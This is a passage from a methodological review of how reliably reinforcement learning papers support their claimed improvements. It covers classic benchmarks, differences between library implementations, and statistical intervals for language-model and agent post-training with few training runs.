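The Control Suite comparison covers nine methods that learn from camera images on six tasks. All of them except Dreamer had been presented as improvements on at least one of the others, usually because of higher average scores per task. Agarwal and colleagues resampled the runs 200,000 times, ranked the methods on each task in every resample, and counted how often each method took each rank.

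Most methods did not consistently rank above the ones they were reported to beat, and the intervals for their mean scores overlapped widely. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported improvements are "spurious". That goes further than the evidence, which leaves most of these claims undecided, because small real improvements also produce overlapping intervals and unstable ranks when there are few runs. Ranks are especially unstable because a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of 300. If two methods differ by 10 points on average and their scores vary by 50, they will often swap places.

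Some of the data also differ from the published experiments. Dreamer's developer supplied runs with settings retuned for fast learning, including higher learning rates and a shorter planning horizon. Comparisons with these runs therefore use a different version of Dreamer from the one other papers had claimed to beat.

### Procgen

On Procgen, all five newer methods did better than PPO, which confirms the most basic claim in each of their papers. The comparisons among the newer methods were less clear. Agarwal and colleagues computed the probability of improvement for each published claim that one of them beat another, and several of these probabilities were only 50–70%.

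The 60% figure estimates how often a single run of one method beats a single run of the other, not the chance that the claim is true. If two methods were equal, ten runs each on 16 games would give an estimate with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so anything above 0.57 would be unlikely to arise by chance. An estimate of 0.65 would be good evidence of a real but modest improvement. With normally distributed scores, a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gain of 0.36 standard deviations, and 0.7 to a gain of 0.74. The values near 0.5 don't settle whether there was an improvement, while those near 0.7 probably reflect real gains.

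One claim did worse, with the re-analysis giving UCB-DrAC, which automatically picks ways of altering the training images, only a 40–50% chance of improving on PLR, which chooses the levels to train on. If anything, this result favours PLR.

The runs came from the developers of two of the methods, IDAAC and MixReg. A method can do worse when other people train it than when its inventors do, so some of these results may reflect how carefully each group trained the competing methods.

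### How the claims turned out

| Claim | Benchmark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CURL beats DER | Atari 100k | Reversed |
| OTR beats DER | Atari 100k | Unsupported, possibly reversed |
| SUNRISE beats DER | Atari 100k | Much smaller gain, remainder unknown |
| SPR beats DER | Atari 100k | Confirmed with more runs |
| SPR beats DrQ | Atari 100k | Undecided with five runs |
| M-IQN beats Rainbow | Atari, 200 million frames | Undecided |
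| C51 beats DQN | Atari, 200 million frames | Undecided when DQN uses Adam |
| Most claims among nine methods | Control Suite | Undecided |
| UCB-DrAC beats PLR | Procgen | Unsupported, possibly reversed |
| Five newer methods beat PPO | Procgen | Confirmed |

Clear reversals are rare among the claims in the table, and the most common problem is a lack of evidence. The table can't be used to estimate how often published claims fail, because Agarwal and colleagues chose four popular benchmarks and a set of influential methods, and for much of the work they relied on other researchers to supply individual runs. Influential papers may be more careful than average, or they may be influential partly because their scores were high by luck. Measuring a failure rate would require a random sample of papers and enough new runs to settle each claim.

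Confirmed gains also tend to shrink for a reason that involves no mistake by anyone. Suppose a new algorithm is truly better by one standard deviation, and its developers compare five runs of each algorithm with a t-test. To reach the 5% level, the observed difference has to be at least

$$2.31 \times \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}} = 1.46\,\sigma$$

if the measured spread matches the true one. An experiment that comes out significant will therefore overstate the gain by nearly half or more, and a larger repetition will probably find something closer to one standard deviation. The same happens, to a lesser degree, when people publish a method only if its average is higher than the baseline's.

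### Gains smaller than the noise

*RLDISCOVER*, from October 2026, includes an unusually direct check of its own claims. Its system uses a language model to repeatedly rewrite parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm, and keeps the versions that train the best agents. The resulting programs had higher average returns than the originals in all 26 combinations of task and algorithm.

These searches started from the research team's own implementations, some of which were weak. The team therefore repeated the search on nine robot-movement tasks, starting from stronger open-source versions of the SAC algorithm. The average again improved on all nine, but the median gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% on the same tasks from the weaker starting point.

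An appendix then divides each gain by a combined seed spread, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the runs before and after the search:

| Task | Gain | Gain divided by combined spread |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Hopper | 20.0% | 0.58 |
| Quadruped Walk | 1.7% | 0.71 |
| Humanoid | 9.3% | 0.94 |
| Cheetah Run | 20.0% | 0.99 |
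| Ant | 27.3% | 1.34 |
| Walker Walk | 0.5% | 1.38 |
| Walker Run | 2.6% | 2.22 |

Six of the nine gains are smaller than one combined spread. The percentages are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Hopper's 20% gain is well within the noise, while Walker Run's 2.6% gain has the strongest evidence of the nine.

A gain smaller than the combined spread could still be statistically significant, because the spread describes single runs and averages of three vary less, but no gain that small is significant here. The paper lists the individual returns for another task, and they show that its standard deviation divides by three instead of two, which makes the spread about 18% smaller than the usual estimate. If the paper uses this formula throughout, Welch's t-test gives a p-value of about 0.05 for Walker Run and more than 0.1 for each of the other eight tasks.

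The nine tasks together provide better evidence. If the search made no difference and each average were equally likely to rise or fall, all nine would move in the same direction only once in 256 experiments. So the search probably improves these algorithms on average, though three runs are too few to show which tasks benefit. Selection could explain part of the pattern, since the system reports the best of several finalists. The team retrained winning programs to reduce this bias, but its standard protocol uses the same three seed numbers for selection and retraining.

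The largest reported improvements need the most careful checking. On a task where a robot arm picks up an object and moves it, the average return rose from 6.8 with the original algorithm to 964.7 with the new program, which the paper reports as a 141-fold improvement. The new program's three runs returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9. One run learned something that the original algorithm had not, but the other two did worse than the original's average.

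### Different code under the same name

More runs would settle most of the undecided claims, but they can't correct for differences between implementations of the same algorithm. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on Half-Cheetah with three publicly available implementations and the same network sizes. Over five runs each, the original code averaged 1,939 points, a second implementation 834 and a third 205. The gap between the original and the third is about six times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to luck. A new method that scored 1,000 could look much better or much worse than TRPO, depending on which implementation it was compared with.

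In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared PPO implementations from five popular libraries. They set the hyperparameters to the same values and trained each implementation five times on each of 56 Atari games, for 1,400 runs in total. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL exceeded the human reference score, compared with fewer than 15% of those with RLlib and Tianshou.

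The three stronger versions were about equally good over the whole suite, but their average scores differed significantly on nine games. With 56 tests at the 5% level, about three games would show a significant difference by chance, so some of the nine may be false alarms. Four of the nine remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

Hundal and colleagues traced part of the problem to a default setting. Baselines allowed longer episodes than the other two libraries, which stopped a game after 108,000 frames. With the same limit, the Baselines average on Atlantis fell from about 2.09 million points to 0.85 million, close to the others, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared. Anyone who had built a new method on Baselines and compared it with PPO from CleanRL could have reported more than double the score on Atlantis without improving the algorithm, and a hundred runs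 per game would only have made that result look more certain.

After Hundal and colleagues reported the problems, developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL found two more inconsistencies that might explain the remaining six games. Tianshou's developers blamed its low scores on a misleading code example, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the library works when set up correctly.

Hundal and colleagues tested whether such differences can change a published conclusion by repeating three experiments from a 2017 paper on the best settings for DDPG on Half-Cheetah, using a different implementation. The original paper recommended a particular network size, no reward rescaling, and a batch size of 128. In the new runs, that batch size was still best, but the recommended network size was no better than one of the alternatives, and rescaling made no clear difference. Hundal and colleagues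 describe the last two results as flipped.

The result is more accurately described as undecided, because each setting had only five runs on a single task. With so few runs, the estimated probability of improvement would have to reach almost 0.9 to be distinguishable from chance, which corresponds to a true difference of about 1.6 standard deviations. The advantages found in 2017 could be real and still have gone undetected. They could also have been luck, in which case a repetition with the original code might have failed too. The PPO experiment is much better evidence that implementations matter.

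Hundal and colleagues also found 23 papers, published between 2017 and 2024, that treated different implementations as interchangeable. Because they searched for papers likely to do this, the count can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. Implementations can differ even when they share a familiar name. For example, the "Rainbow" in the comparison with M-IQN is Dopamine's version, which leaves out three components of the original algorithm.

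### Has reporting improved?

Henderson and colleagues listed the number of runs in seven well-known papers from 2015 to 2017. None used more than nine, and two reported only the best few of a larger set. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec and colleagues, 2024) examined how influential papers drew their learning curves. The shaded area around a curve had at least four meanings: a standard deviation, half a standard deviation, the range from the lowest run to the highest, or a 95% bootstrap interval. Five papers did not explain the shading or had none. Most of these papers appeared before 2021, so they mainly show what later researchers had to compare their results with.

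Jordan and colleagues took 188 reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022, set aside the theoretical ones and classified the experiments in the other 144. Of these, 131 (91%) included benchmark comparisons, and 51 (35%) had experiments designed to show how an algorithm works. This confirms how much the field relies on comparisons, but they did not count runs or intervals. They write that few researchers have adopted more rigorous and resource-intensive methods, but give no number. Mathieu and colleagues did count runs in their survey of another 2022 conference, and found that most papers on simulated robots used only three to five.

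None of these surveys measures the same practice before and after 2021, when Agarwal and colleagues published their recommendations, so we can't say how much reporting has improved. The recommended tools do seem to have spread. The software accompanying *Open RL Benchmark* can draw bootstrap intervals and performance profiles with one command, and the 2025 comparison of PPO implementations used both methods. NeurIPS has asked authors to complete a reproducibility checklist since 2019, and the 2021 version asks whether they report error bars.

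The number of runs seems to have changed less. Huang and colleagues used three new runs per environment in their demonstration, Hundal and colleagues used five, and most of the results in *RLDISCOVER* come from three. Five runs per game can be enough for a summary over 56 games, but not for the single-task conclusions that often appear in the same papers.

Publishing individual runs may be the more useful change, because others can then re-analyse a claim without training any agents. Huang and colleagues found that researchers usually share only the curves printed in their papers, and that many libraries come with summaries but not the underlying data. Their collection contains nearly 25,000 runs, which took about eight years of computing time, with the settings and software versions needed to repeat each one.

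## Reinforcement learning of language models and agents: few trainings, many test questions

Researchers also use reinforcement learning to improve pretrained language models. The model writes several answers to each training question, a program checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. A paper often has only one to three training runs per method, but each trained model answers hundreds or thousands of test questions, sometimes several times each, so the results no longer form a grid of tasks and runs.

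Researchers train language models only a few times per experiment because each run takes so much computing time. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*, trained models of seven to nine billion parameters to answer questions about images. One run of their method on the largest model took 89 hours on eight GPUs, or about 30 GPU-days. They tested their models on 14 benchmarks, generating eight answers to each question, but repeated the training with other seeds for only two methods on one model.

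### Training runs, questions and answers

A language model's score varies for three reasons. Training again would produce a somewhat different model. Another set of test questions might be easier or harder. And the same model can answer the same question correctly one time and wrongly the next, because it usually picks each word with some randomness.

Suppose a researcher trains $R$ models by one method, tests them all on the same $Q$ questions and samples $K$ answers per question. The variance of the average score is roughly

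$$V = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{RQK}$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{training}}$ is the spread between training runs, $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is how much the chance of a correct answer differs between questions, and $\sigma_{\text{answer}}$ is the randomness of single answers. (The formula leaves out a term for questions that one run happens to learn and another doesn't.)

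In an invented example, a method produces models that answer 70% of questions correctly, with a spread of 3 percentage points between training runs. The question variance is 0.15 and the answer variance is 0.06.

| Training runs | Questions | Answers per question | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 64 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 4 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 500 | 4 | 2.5 |

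Sixteen times as many answers make almost no difference, and ten times as many questions help less than two more training runs.

An interval computed from one model's answers includes only the last two terms of the formula. In the first row it would be ±3.6 points, while the full uncertainty about the method is ±6.9. The interval applies only to that model, because one model's answers contain no information about how a second training run would have turned out.

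When two methods are tested on the same questions, much of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels in the comparison. If the claim is only about those questions, that uncertainty disappears entirely. The uncertainty from variation between training runs remains in both cases.

### The same training three times

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) directly measured the variation between training runs. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and the resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples instead of learning from rewards, so the scores illustrate how much training can vary but don't measure the variation in reinforcement learning.

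All three models answered the same 1,000 questions and always chose the most probable next word, so neither the questions nor random sampling can explain the gap. The standard deviation between the runs is 4.4 points. The usual interval over questions is ±3.4, a standard error of 1.7. If 4.4 is the true spread between runs, an interval for a single training run that accounts for variation in both runs and questions is about ±9.2.

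Most of the drop in the second run came from logic questions, where it scored 35.6 and the other two runs scored 56.2 and 54.0. If the overall score weights its three subject areas equally, logic accounts for about 6.5 points of the 7.6-point drop. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trace such swings to a change in answering habits. In one case, a new seed cut the share of true statements that a model labelled correctly from 84.7% to 17.3%, because the model had started answering "unknown". The second run also left out the requested final line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others.

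Before this check, they had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes and had built five more training datasets to fix what looked like a data problem. Nearly all those differences came from single runs and were smaller than the 7.7 points between the best and worst seeds, so they withdrew five conclusions. They kept one finding, a 6.9-point difference between two kinds of recipe, because it came from 15 separately trained models and had a p-value of 0.0008.

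Even two identical trainings, though, would differ by more than the 7.7-point range about one time in five if the standard deviation is 4.4 points. The standard deviation is itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7 points. That interval also assumes normally distributed scores, but two runs near 76 and one near 69 look more like an occasional failure.

The spread also depends on what the researcher measures. Median reasoning length varied only from 132 to 152 words across the three seeds, and all three models reasoned in Greek throughout. The large reductions in length compared with the original model are therefore much better established than any single-run accuracy difference.

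### Re-testing published models

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, checked whether published gains in mathematical reasoning hold up. They downloaded finished models and retested them under common conditions. They trained no models, so their seeds are evaluation seeds, which change the sampled answers but not the model.

They first tested nine models 20 times each on three benchmarks. One was AIME'24, a set of 30 questions from a 2024 American mathematics competition, each worth 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15-point figure can't be a standard deviation on this benchmark, because the score on 30 independently answered questions has a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points. It may be the gap between the best and worst seeds. One evaluation is far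 too noisy to compare models, and they recommend averaging at least ten.

Test conditions also affected scores. The same model's AIME'24 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters, and changing the randomness of its answers moved scores by up to 15 points.

They then tested each model ten times on the three smallest benchmarks and three times on three larger ones, with settings tuned for each model. The models below all started from R1-Distill, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and went through further reinforcement learning:

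| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 49.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 53.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but these disappeared. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

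That verdict is too strict on some of the others. The "±" in their results is the standard deviation of single evaluations, and the average of ten evaluations is about three times as precise. STILL-3's gain of 6.0 points on AIME'24, which they count as not significant, has a standard error of 2.3, so it is probably real on those 30 questions. FastCuRL gained as much as DeepScaleR on average. Its gain fell from 7.6 points on AIME'24 to 4.7 on AIME'25, a newer set of 30 questions, but that difference is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence of the overfitting they suspect.

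Larger gains survived when reinforcement learning started from base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. On the benchmark MATH500, one such model with seven billion parameters rose from 64.3 to 79.4 with a method called Oat-Zero. Another rose from 64.6 to 83.9 with Open Reasoner Zero. The reinforcement-learned models often still scored below the versions that the base models' developer had tuned to follow instructions. Open Reasoner Zero was the main exception, beating that version on five of the six benchmarks. (The text of the paper says all six, but its results show a lower score on the benchmark Minerva.)

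These results describe individual models, each usually from a single training run that its developers may have picked from several. DeepScaleR's gain shows that this model is better than its starting point, but a second training by the same recipe might gain less, and a second training of Open-RS might gain more. The starting point is a fixed model, so a gain over it depends on the luck of one training run, while a comparison between FastCuRL and DeepScaleR depends on the luck of two. The models are also small and date from early 2025 or before, so the study does not establish how well reinforcement learning works in the much larger models that companies have trained since.

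### A budget for training runs

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (subtitled *What Broke & Why*), put the spread between training runs at about 5 points. The standard sample-size formula then gives the number of runs each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true gain:

| True gain | Training runs per method |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 |
| 3 points | 44 |
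| 2 points | 99 |

At the training times Xiao and colleagues report for their largest model, 16 runs each of their method and GRPO, a standard method, would take about 935 GPU-days, and 99 runs each would take about 5,800.

In a caption in the book, Verma calls a 5-point gain "already defensible at three" runs, which contradicts the formula. With a spread of 5 points, a 5-point gain is one standard deviation. In simulations by Colas and colleagues, Welch's t-test detected a difference of that size only 12% of the time with three runs per algorithm.

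The formula needs the spread in scores between independent training runs. Researchers often have other measures of spread, such as the variation in score between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) within one run, or the sampling error over test questions. Verma points out that neither can justify a choice of how many training runs to do.

The spread can also differ from 5 points in language-model training. The required number of runs grows with the square of the spread, so a method with a spread of 1 point needs only about four runs to detect a 2-point gain, or six if the researcher has to estimate the spread. Verma found that a version of a model with weights stored in a compressed 4-bit format varied only a third as much between runs as the standard version, which cut the required number of runs from 56 to about seven. However, establishing such a ratio takes many runs. If each spread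 were estimated from three runs, one would be at least three times the other about one time in five by chance alone.

More test questions address a different problem, the uncertainty in a single model's score. With a score near 50%, the 95% interval is ±16.3 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 for 500. One of Verma's search agents scored 66.7% on a trivia benchmark with about 36 questions, and 55.6% with 500. The team had been choosing between checkpoints by their scores on the smaller tests, so some of the high scores were probably due to luck.

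Evaluations can disagree even when the tests are larger. Two evaluations of the team's best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall scores of 30.8% and about 23.1%. Question sampling is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so something else about the two evaluations probably differed. Verma does not resolve the absolute score and claims only that this checkpoint ranked first in both.

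### Intervals from three training runs

Few groups can afford 16 training runs per method, but some now do three. Xiao and colleagues trained their largest model with their own method, VEP-RL, and with an existing one, DAPO, using the same three seeds for both. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks:

| Seed | DAPO | VEP-RL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 84.64 | 87.88 | 3.24 |
| 43 | 84.18 | 87.88 | 3.70 |
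| 44 | 84.79 | 87.29 | 2.50 |

The mean gain is 3.15 points. The three gains have a standard deviation of 0.61, so the standard error is 0.61/√3 = 0.35. With three pairs the t multiplier is 4.30, and the 95% interval is

$$3.15 \pm 4.30 \times 0.35 = 1.64 \text{ to } 4.65$$

The paired t-test gives a p-value of 0.012.

Both the interval and the p-value assume that gains are normally distributed, and three numbers are too few to check this. A sign-flip test, which doesn't assume normality, can't give a p-value below 0.25 with three pairs, however large the gains are.

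The assumption of normality rules out occasional failures of the kind that the Greek fine-tuning seemed to show. Suppose one VEP-RL training run in five fails and scores 8 points lower than a successful run, while DAPO never fails. Three runs would contain no failure about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). If the successful runs gained 3.15 points on average, the true mean gain would be 3.15 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.55, just below the interval.

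The worst VEP-RL run beat the best DAPO run by 2.50 points, while runs of the same method differed by at most 0.61. Even without assuming normality, a real gain is by far the most plausible explanation. The assumption mainly affects how precisely we know the size of the gain.

Sharing seeds didn't reduce the noise. The paired scores have a correlation of about −0.7, so the gains vary more than they would if the runs were independent. An unpaired t-interval would be 2.4 to 3.9, half as wide as the paired one. Three pairs give almost no information about the true correlation, which is a good reason to choose between the paired and unpaired analyses before seeing the scores.

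The interval also applies only to this model and these benchmarks. For the two smaller models, Xiao and colleagues report gains of 2.44 and 1.93 points over the best competitor, from one training run each. The test conditions also differed in the first comparison, which used eight randomly sampled answers per question for VEP-RL and one deterministic answer for the competitor.

#### Resampling three training runs

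A bootstrap over the three VEP-RL gains would give an interval of 2.50 to 3.70. This is less than half as wide as the t-interval, but bootstrap intervals from three runs usually have only 75% coverage.

*How Much, Then Where* uses a clustered bootstrap, which keeps the answers of each trained model together. It compares its method, FACTOR, with an earlier one, SERL, for agents that act in a simulated household, an online shop and a virtual science laboratory. Each of its 10,000 resamples draws three seeds with replacement, then draws test tasks within each seed and computes the difference between the methods. The paper gives the gain for every seed, so a t-interval over the seeds is easy to add:

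| Environment | Gains for the three seeds | Clustered bootstrap | t-interval over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household) | 2.20, 2.96, 1.44 | 0.8 to 3.8 | 0.3 to 4.1 |
| WebShop (online shop) | 2.40, 3.43, 1.37 | 0.9 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 5.0 |
| ScienceWorld (laboratory) | 4.30, 4.60, 3.70 | 2.2 to 6.4 | 3.1 to 5.3 |

On WebShop, the bootstrap interval excludes zero but the t-interval includes it. Resampling three seeds understates the variation between training runs, and the t-interval corrects for this if the gains are normally distributed.

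On ScienceWorld the bootstrap interval is wider than the t-interval because it includes uncertainty from the choice of test tasks, while the t-interval treats the tasks as fixed. The bootstrap probably still understates this uncertainty, because it draws tasks separately for each seed even though all the trained models were tested on the same tasks. If many of those tasks happen to suit FACTOR, the scores for all three seeds rise together. Drawing one set of tasks per resample and using it for every seed would account for this.

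*How Much, Then Where* also reports tests over tasks for the models trained with seed 42. On WebShop, FACTOR succeeded on 31 instructions where SERL failed, and the reverse happened on 14. An exact test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.02, and the paper reports 0.005 from a different test. Either value is evidence that one trained model beats the other, but the paper calls these tests descriptive because they leave out the variation between training runs.

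#### Ranks from three seeds

Three seeds can support a claim about ranks if the researcher makes the prediction in advance. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward rules using three training seeds for each. One rewards only answers that match the reference exactly, and the other two are based on F1, a score that gives credit for partial matches. The exact-match rule came last, with a p-value of about 0.037.

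That value equals (1/3)³ = 1/27, the chance that one particular rule comes last under all three seeds if the rules are equally good. The chance that any of the three does is 3/27 = 0.111, which the paper also reports as a conservative version. The smaller value is right only if the researchers had named the exact-match rule before training.

The order of the two F1 rules reversed under one of the seeds, and the paper does not conclude which is better. It also states that its method of selecting checkpoints inflated the scores, and that only one of the exact-match rule's three gaps, 6.9 points, is clearly larger than this inflation. Several runs were still improving when training stopped, so the exact-match rule may simply lead to slower learning.

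### Many attempts by one agent

Testing an agent many times raises its own statistical problems, even without retraining. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* studies agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen and tapping. Its benchmark, DigiWorld, has 15 apps and 387 scenarios, such as sending money to a contact. Each scenario has many configurations, which differ in the amounts and names, the stored data, the visual style and the starting screen.

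The configurations matter because an agent can succeed on a fixed task without understanding it. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks that always start from the same state, a script that replayed a model's recorded clicks without reading the screen succeeded on 71.1% of the tasks, compared with 70.6% for the model itself. On DigiWorld, the script succeeded on 6.9% and the model on 45.7%. Repeating the OSWorld tasks thousands of times would give the script a very narrow interval around a score that poorly predicts its success in new situations.

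#### Intervals for a success rate

For one configuration, the data are a few successes and failures. The textbook interval for a success rate, the Wald interval, is $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/R}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate and $R$ now stands for the number of attempts. It has zero width whenever all attempts succeed or all fail. The Wilson interval moves the centre towards one half and never has zero width. For $S$ successes in $R$ attempts, with $z = 1.96$, it is

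$$\frac{1}{R + z^2}\left(S + \frac{z^2}{2} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\frac{S(R-S)}{R} + \frac{z^2}{4}}\right)$$

After three successes in three attempts, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 44% to 100%. After two successes in three, it runs from 21% to 94%, while the Wald interval runs from 13% to an impossible 120%.

With three attempts, the Wald interval's coverage was only 25%, compared with about 95% for the Wilson interval. This is because agents on DigiWorld failed every attempt on about 68% of configurations and succeeded every time on nearly all the rest. The simulated success rates were therefore mostly close to 0 or 1, so most sets of three attempts gave a Wald interval of zero width. For a task with a 50% success rate, the Wald interval's coverage would be 75%.

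The Wilson interval's 95% coverage is an average over success rates, and its coverage at a particular rate can be lower. With three attempts and a true success rate of 95%, the interval contains that rate only when all three attempts succeed, which happens 86% of the time. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage at every rate, but it is wider.

#### The hierarchical bootstrap

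A score for the whole suite averages over apps, scenarios, configurations and attempts. The plain stratified bootstrap resamples only the lowest level. The hierarchical bootstrap in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* resamples every level below the apps:

1. Within each app, draw as many scenarios as it has, with replacement.
2. Within each drawn scenario, resample the configurations, separately for each feature that varies.
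3. Within each configuration, resample the attempts.
4. Average the results within each app, then average the apps.
5. Repeat many times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

The apps stay fixed because the researchers chose them by hand and want each to count equally. Simulations with variation modelled on DigiWorld gave these results:

| Levels resampled | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
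| Attempts | 17% |
| Attempts and configurations | 56% |
| Attempts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Resampling attempts is still appropriate for a claim about exactly these scenarios and configurations, just as a stratified bootstrap is appropriate for a claim about the 26 games of Atari 100k. The 17% comes from the simulation, which tested a broader claim about how an agent would do on other scenarios and configurations of the same kind.

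The size of the problem depends on how much the scenarios differ. In a second simulation, with ten scenarios per app, intervals from resampling only the attempts contained the true value 60% of the time. The full hierarchical interval was five times as wide and always contained the true value, so it was wider than necessary. One likely reason is that resampling several levels at once counts some of the noise twice.

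The study then tested three commercial models with 20 attempts per sampled configuration. The intervals for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro overlapped broadly, and the paper concludes that the difference between them isn't statistically meaningful. An interval on the difference would be a better test, because both models attempted the same scenarios and resampling those scenarios jointly would cancel much of the variation in difficulty.

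All the models in this study were fixed, so its intervals describe particular agents, not methods of training them. To compare training methods, a researcher would also have to resample training runs, as an additional level. With three runs, resampling at that level would be as weak as any bootstrap of three numbers, no matter how many configurations each trained agent attempts. It is safer to compute one suite score per training run and put a t-interval around those scores, though the interval will often be uncomfortably wide.
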